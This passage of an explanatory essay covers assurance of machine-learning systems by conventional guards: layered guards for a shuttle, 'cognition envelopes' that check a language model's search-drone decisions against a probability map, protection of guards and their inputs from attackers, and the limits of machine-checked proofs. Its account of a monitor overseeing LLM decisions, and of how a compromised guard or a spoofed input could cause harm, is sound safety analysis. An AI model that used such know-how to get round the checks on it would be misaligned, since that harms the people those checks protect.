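Guards are useful because engineers can rely on them without a near-complete understanding of the neural network. They can work well for a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace, for example. A conventional navigation system can detect that the drone is about to leave, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back, whatever the learned function outputs.

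The argument for assuring the learned parts is that simple guards are often too crude. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but had no effect on sideways collisions at junctions, the type at issue in the shuttle example. Sudden braking is also unpleasant and sometimes dangerous, and a guard against collisions does not stop a robotaxi from obstructing a fire engine. Defenders of simple guards can reply that a guard need not determine how the danger arose, because only a few responses are possible in the last second, mainly braking and swerving, but this holds only if the guard detects the danger in time.

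Detection requires both perspectives. The program that compares a gap with 120 metres can require almost no trust in machine learning, but it still needs a measurement of the gap. The shuttle's radar may report a manhole cover as an obstacle, and the developers might add a learned classifier to avoid needless waits. The guard's arithmetic would still be easy to verify, but its input would now depend on a network, and the developers would need evidence about that network's data and error rate, as they do for the decision function.

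Bloomfield and Rushby suggest arranging several guards in layers, as nuclear plants do. In a car, a learned safety system with its own perception would correct most of the main system's errors smoothly, and a conventional emergency system would handle the rest. For example, if the main system misclassified an obstruction as a cardboard box and prepared to drive over it, the safety system could change lanes before the emergency system had to brake hard.

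The learned safety system then supports only a modest claim. Suppose the shuttle makes 60 turns a day and its decision function proposes an unsafe turn once in 1,000. The emergency system has to act about once every 17 days. If the learned safety system catches 90% of the errors first, the emergency system has to act only about twice a year. Testers can check a 90% detection rate with a few dozen errors, but the strict part of the claim still depends on the emergency system.

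Changing the task may be better than either approach. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that a shuttle on its own track would not need sophisticated perception. At a junction with a traffic light, the guard could check the light instead of the traffic, provided that drivers obey it.

### Cognition envelopes on search drones

A guard can also check whether a decision makes sense. For example, a drone looking for a lost hiker may fly safely but search the wrong side of a river. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "cognition envelope" for a guard that compares a language model's decision with outside evidence before the system acts on it.

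In experiments from 2025, a drone photographs a possible clue, such as a dropped mitten. A pipeline built on a GPT-4-class model describes the clue, judges whether it is relevant, and proposes where to search next. The envelope contains a separate map of where the person is likely to be, calculated from the last sighting, the time since then, walking speeds on the terrain, and people's tendency to follow features such as trails and shorelines. The envelope approves a proposed area if it ranks high enough on the map and its probability is high enough relative to that of the most likely area. It sends borderline proposals to a person and rejects the rest. A second check limits the use of time and battery power.

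The researchers wrote ten search missions, half adapted from real cases, and varied the clue, the conditions and the elapsed time. The pipeline judged relevance correctly for 57 of 60 clues. The table shows the envelope's decisions when the map did not account for the new clue.

| Position of the clue | Approved | Sent to a person | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the expected search area | 53% | 43% | 5% |
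| Far from it | 26% | 30% | 44% |

The envelope clearly distinguished plausible places from implausible ones. But the percentages do not show how many rejected plans were bad, and a real clue can turn up in an unlikely place. When the researchers updated the map to include the clue, more plans in both groups passed the envelope's check, which is sensible if the clue is genuine. However, the map is updated only if the pipeline has classified the clue as relevant, so an error in that classification can make the guard wrong as well as the plan, which is a mild form of the shared-sensor problem.

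The envelope also relaxes its thresholds as the map becomes less certain, which is reasonable for a search because a team that does not know where to look should explore. The shuttle's guard should do the opposite and require a longer gap when it has less information. Calculating the map took between 3 seconds and a minute, which is usually fast enough for a search but too slow for a shuttle in the middle of a turn. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept, and the missions were simulated.

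### The trustworthiness module and the security of the guard

The trustworthiness module that Fourastier and colleagues proposed in 2020 has the same general purpose. Their paper is indexed under "safety monitoring design" and "policy-based governance", which suggests that the module monitors decisions and enforces stated policies. They also discuss how to mitigate safety violations by the cognitive functions, and expect security mechanisms to be closely tied to the system's design.

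That expectation seems justified, because an attacker who controls the guard can approve any turn. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (December 2026) reported flaws in two components that check other software. One was the Linux eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they run inside the operating system's core. The other was Caliptra, a design for the part of a chip that determines which software can be trusted. Its flaw could have allowed unverified software to run. Both components are much more complicated than a rule about 120 metres, but the shuttle's guard would probably depend on components like them. The guard's developers could run it on a separate computer, accept only signed updates, and have outsiders review it.

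The guard's inputs need protection too. A roadside camera could alert the shuttle to a motorcycle hidden behind a van, but a false message that the road is clear could cause a crash. *A Framework for Dynamic Trustworthiness Assessment in Cooperative and Automated Vehicles* (2025), from 5GAA, an association of car and telecommunications companies, proposes that vehicles compare the actual trustworthiness of outside data with the level that the decision requires. A simpler rule would let outside messages block the shuttle's turn but never permit one, so an attacker could delay the shuttle but not send it into traffic.

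### What cheaper proofs leave open

A machine-checked proof is among the best evidence that a guard is free of faults, and such proofs are becoming much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that they used to take years of expert effort. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used its model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The shuttle's guard is far smaller than a typical library, so a proof that it blocks every turn with a reported gap under 120 metres should now be feasible, as should a new proof after each update.

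EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs establish only that programs finish without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, for inputs under 64 MB in a modelled computing environment. A guard that never crashes could still approve the wrong turns. Somebody has to specify the right behaviour before anyone can prove that a system follows it, as Metz points out in *Cyber Defence*, and designers cannot anticipate everything that happens in use.

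The software that runs may also differ from what the proof covers. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a memory error in the runtime software beneath a verified compression program. FlashProve is Anthropic's system for proving which language model produced a reply. Anthropic warns that the system's published paper, proved protocol and running code may not match, and that people have to compare them by hand (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026).

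For the shuttle, a proof about the guard's code would not show whether the radar detects motorcycles, whether anyone drives faster than 20 m/s, or whether the brakes respond in 0.3 seconds. In Littlewood and Rushby's formula, the proof lowers P_B but does little to reduce C. With C at one in 100,000 and a learned function that fails once in 1,000 turns, reducing P_B from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 lowers the bound only from 11 to 10.1 in a million. The developers would probably gain more by adding a different kind of sensor, or by asking somebody outside the project whether 120 metres is the right limit.
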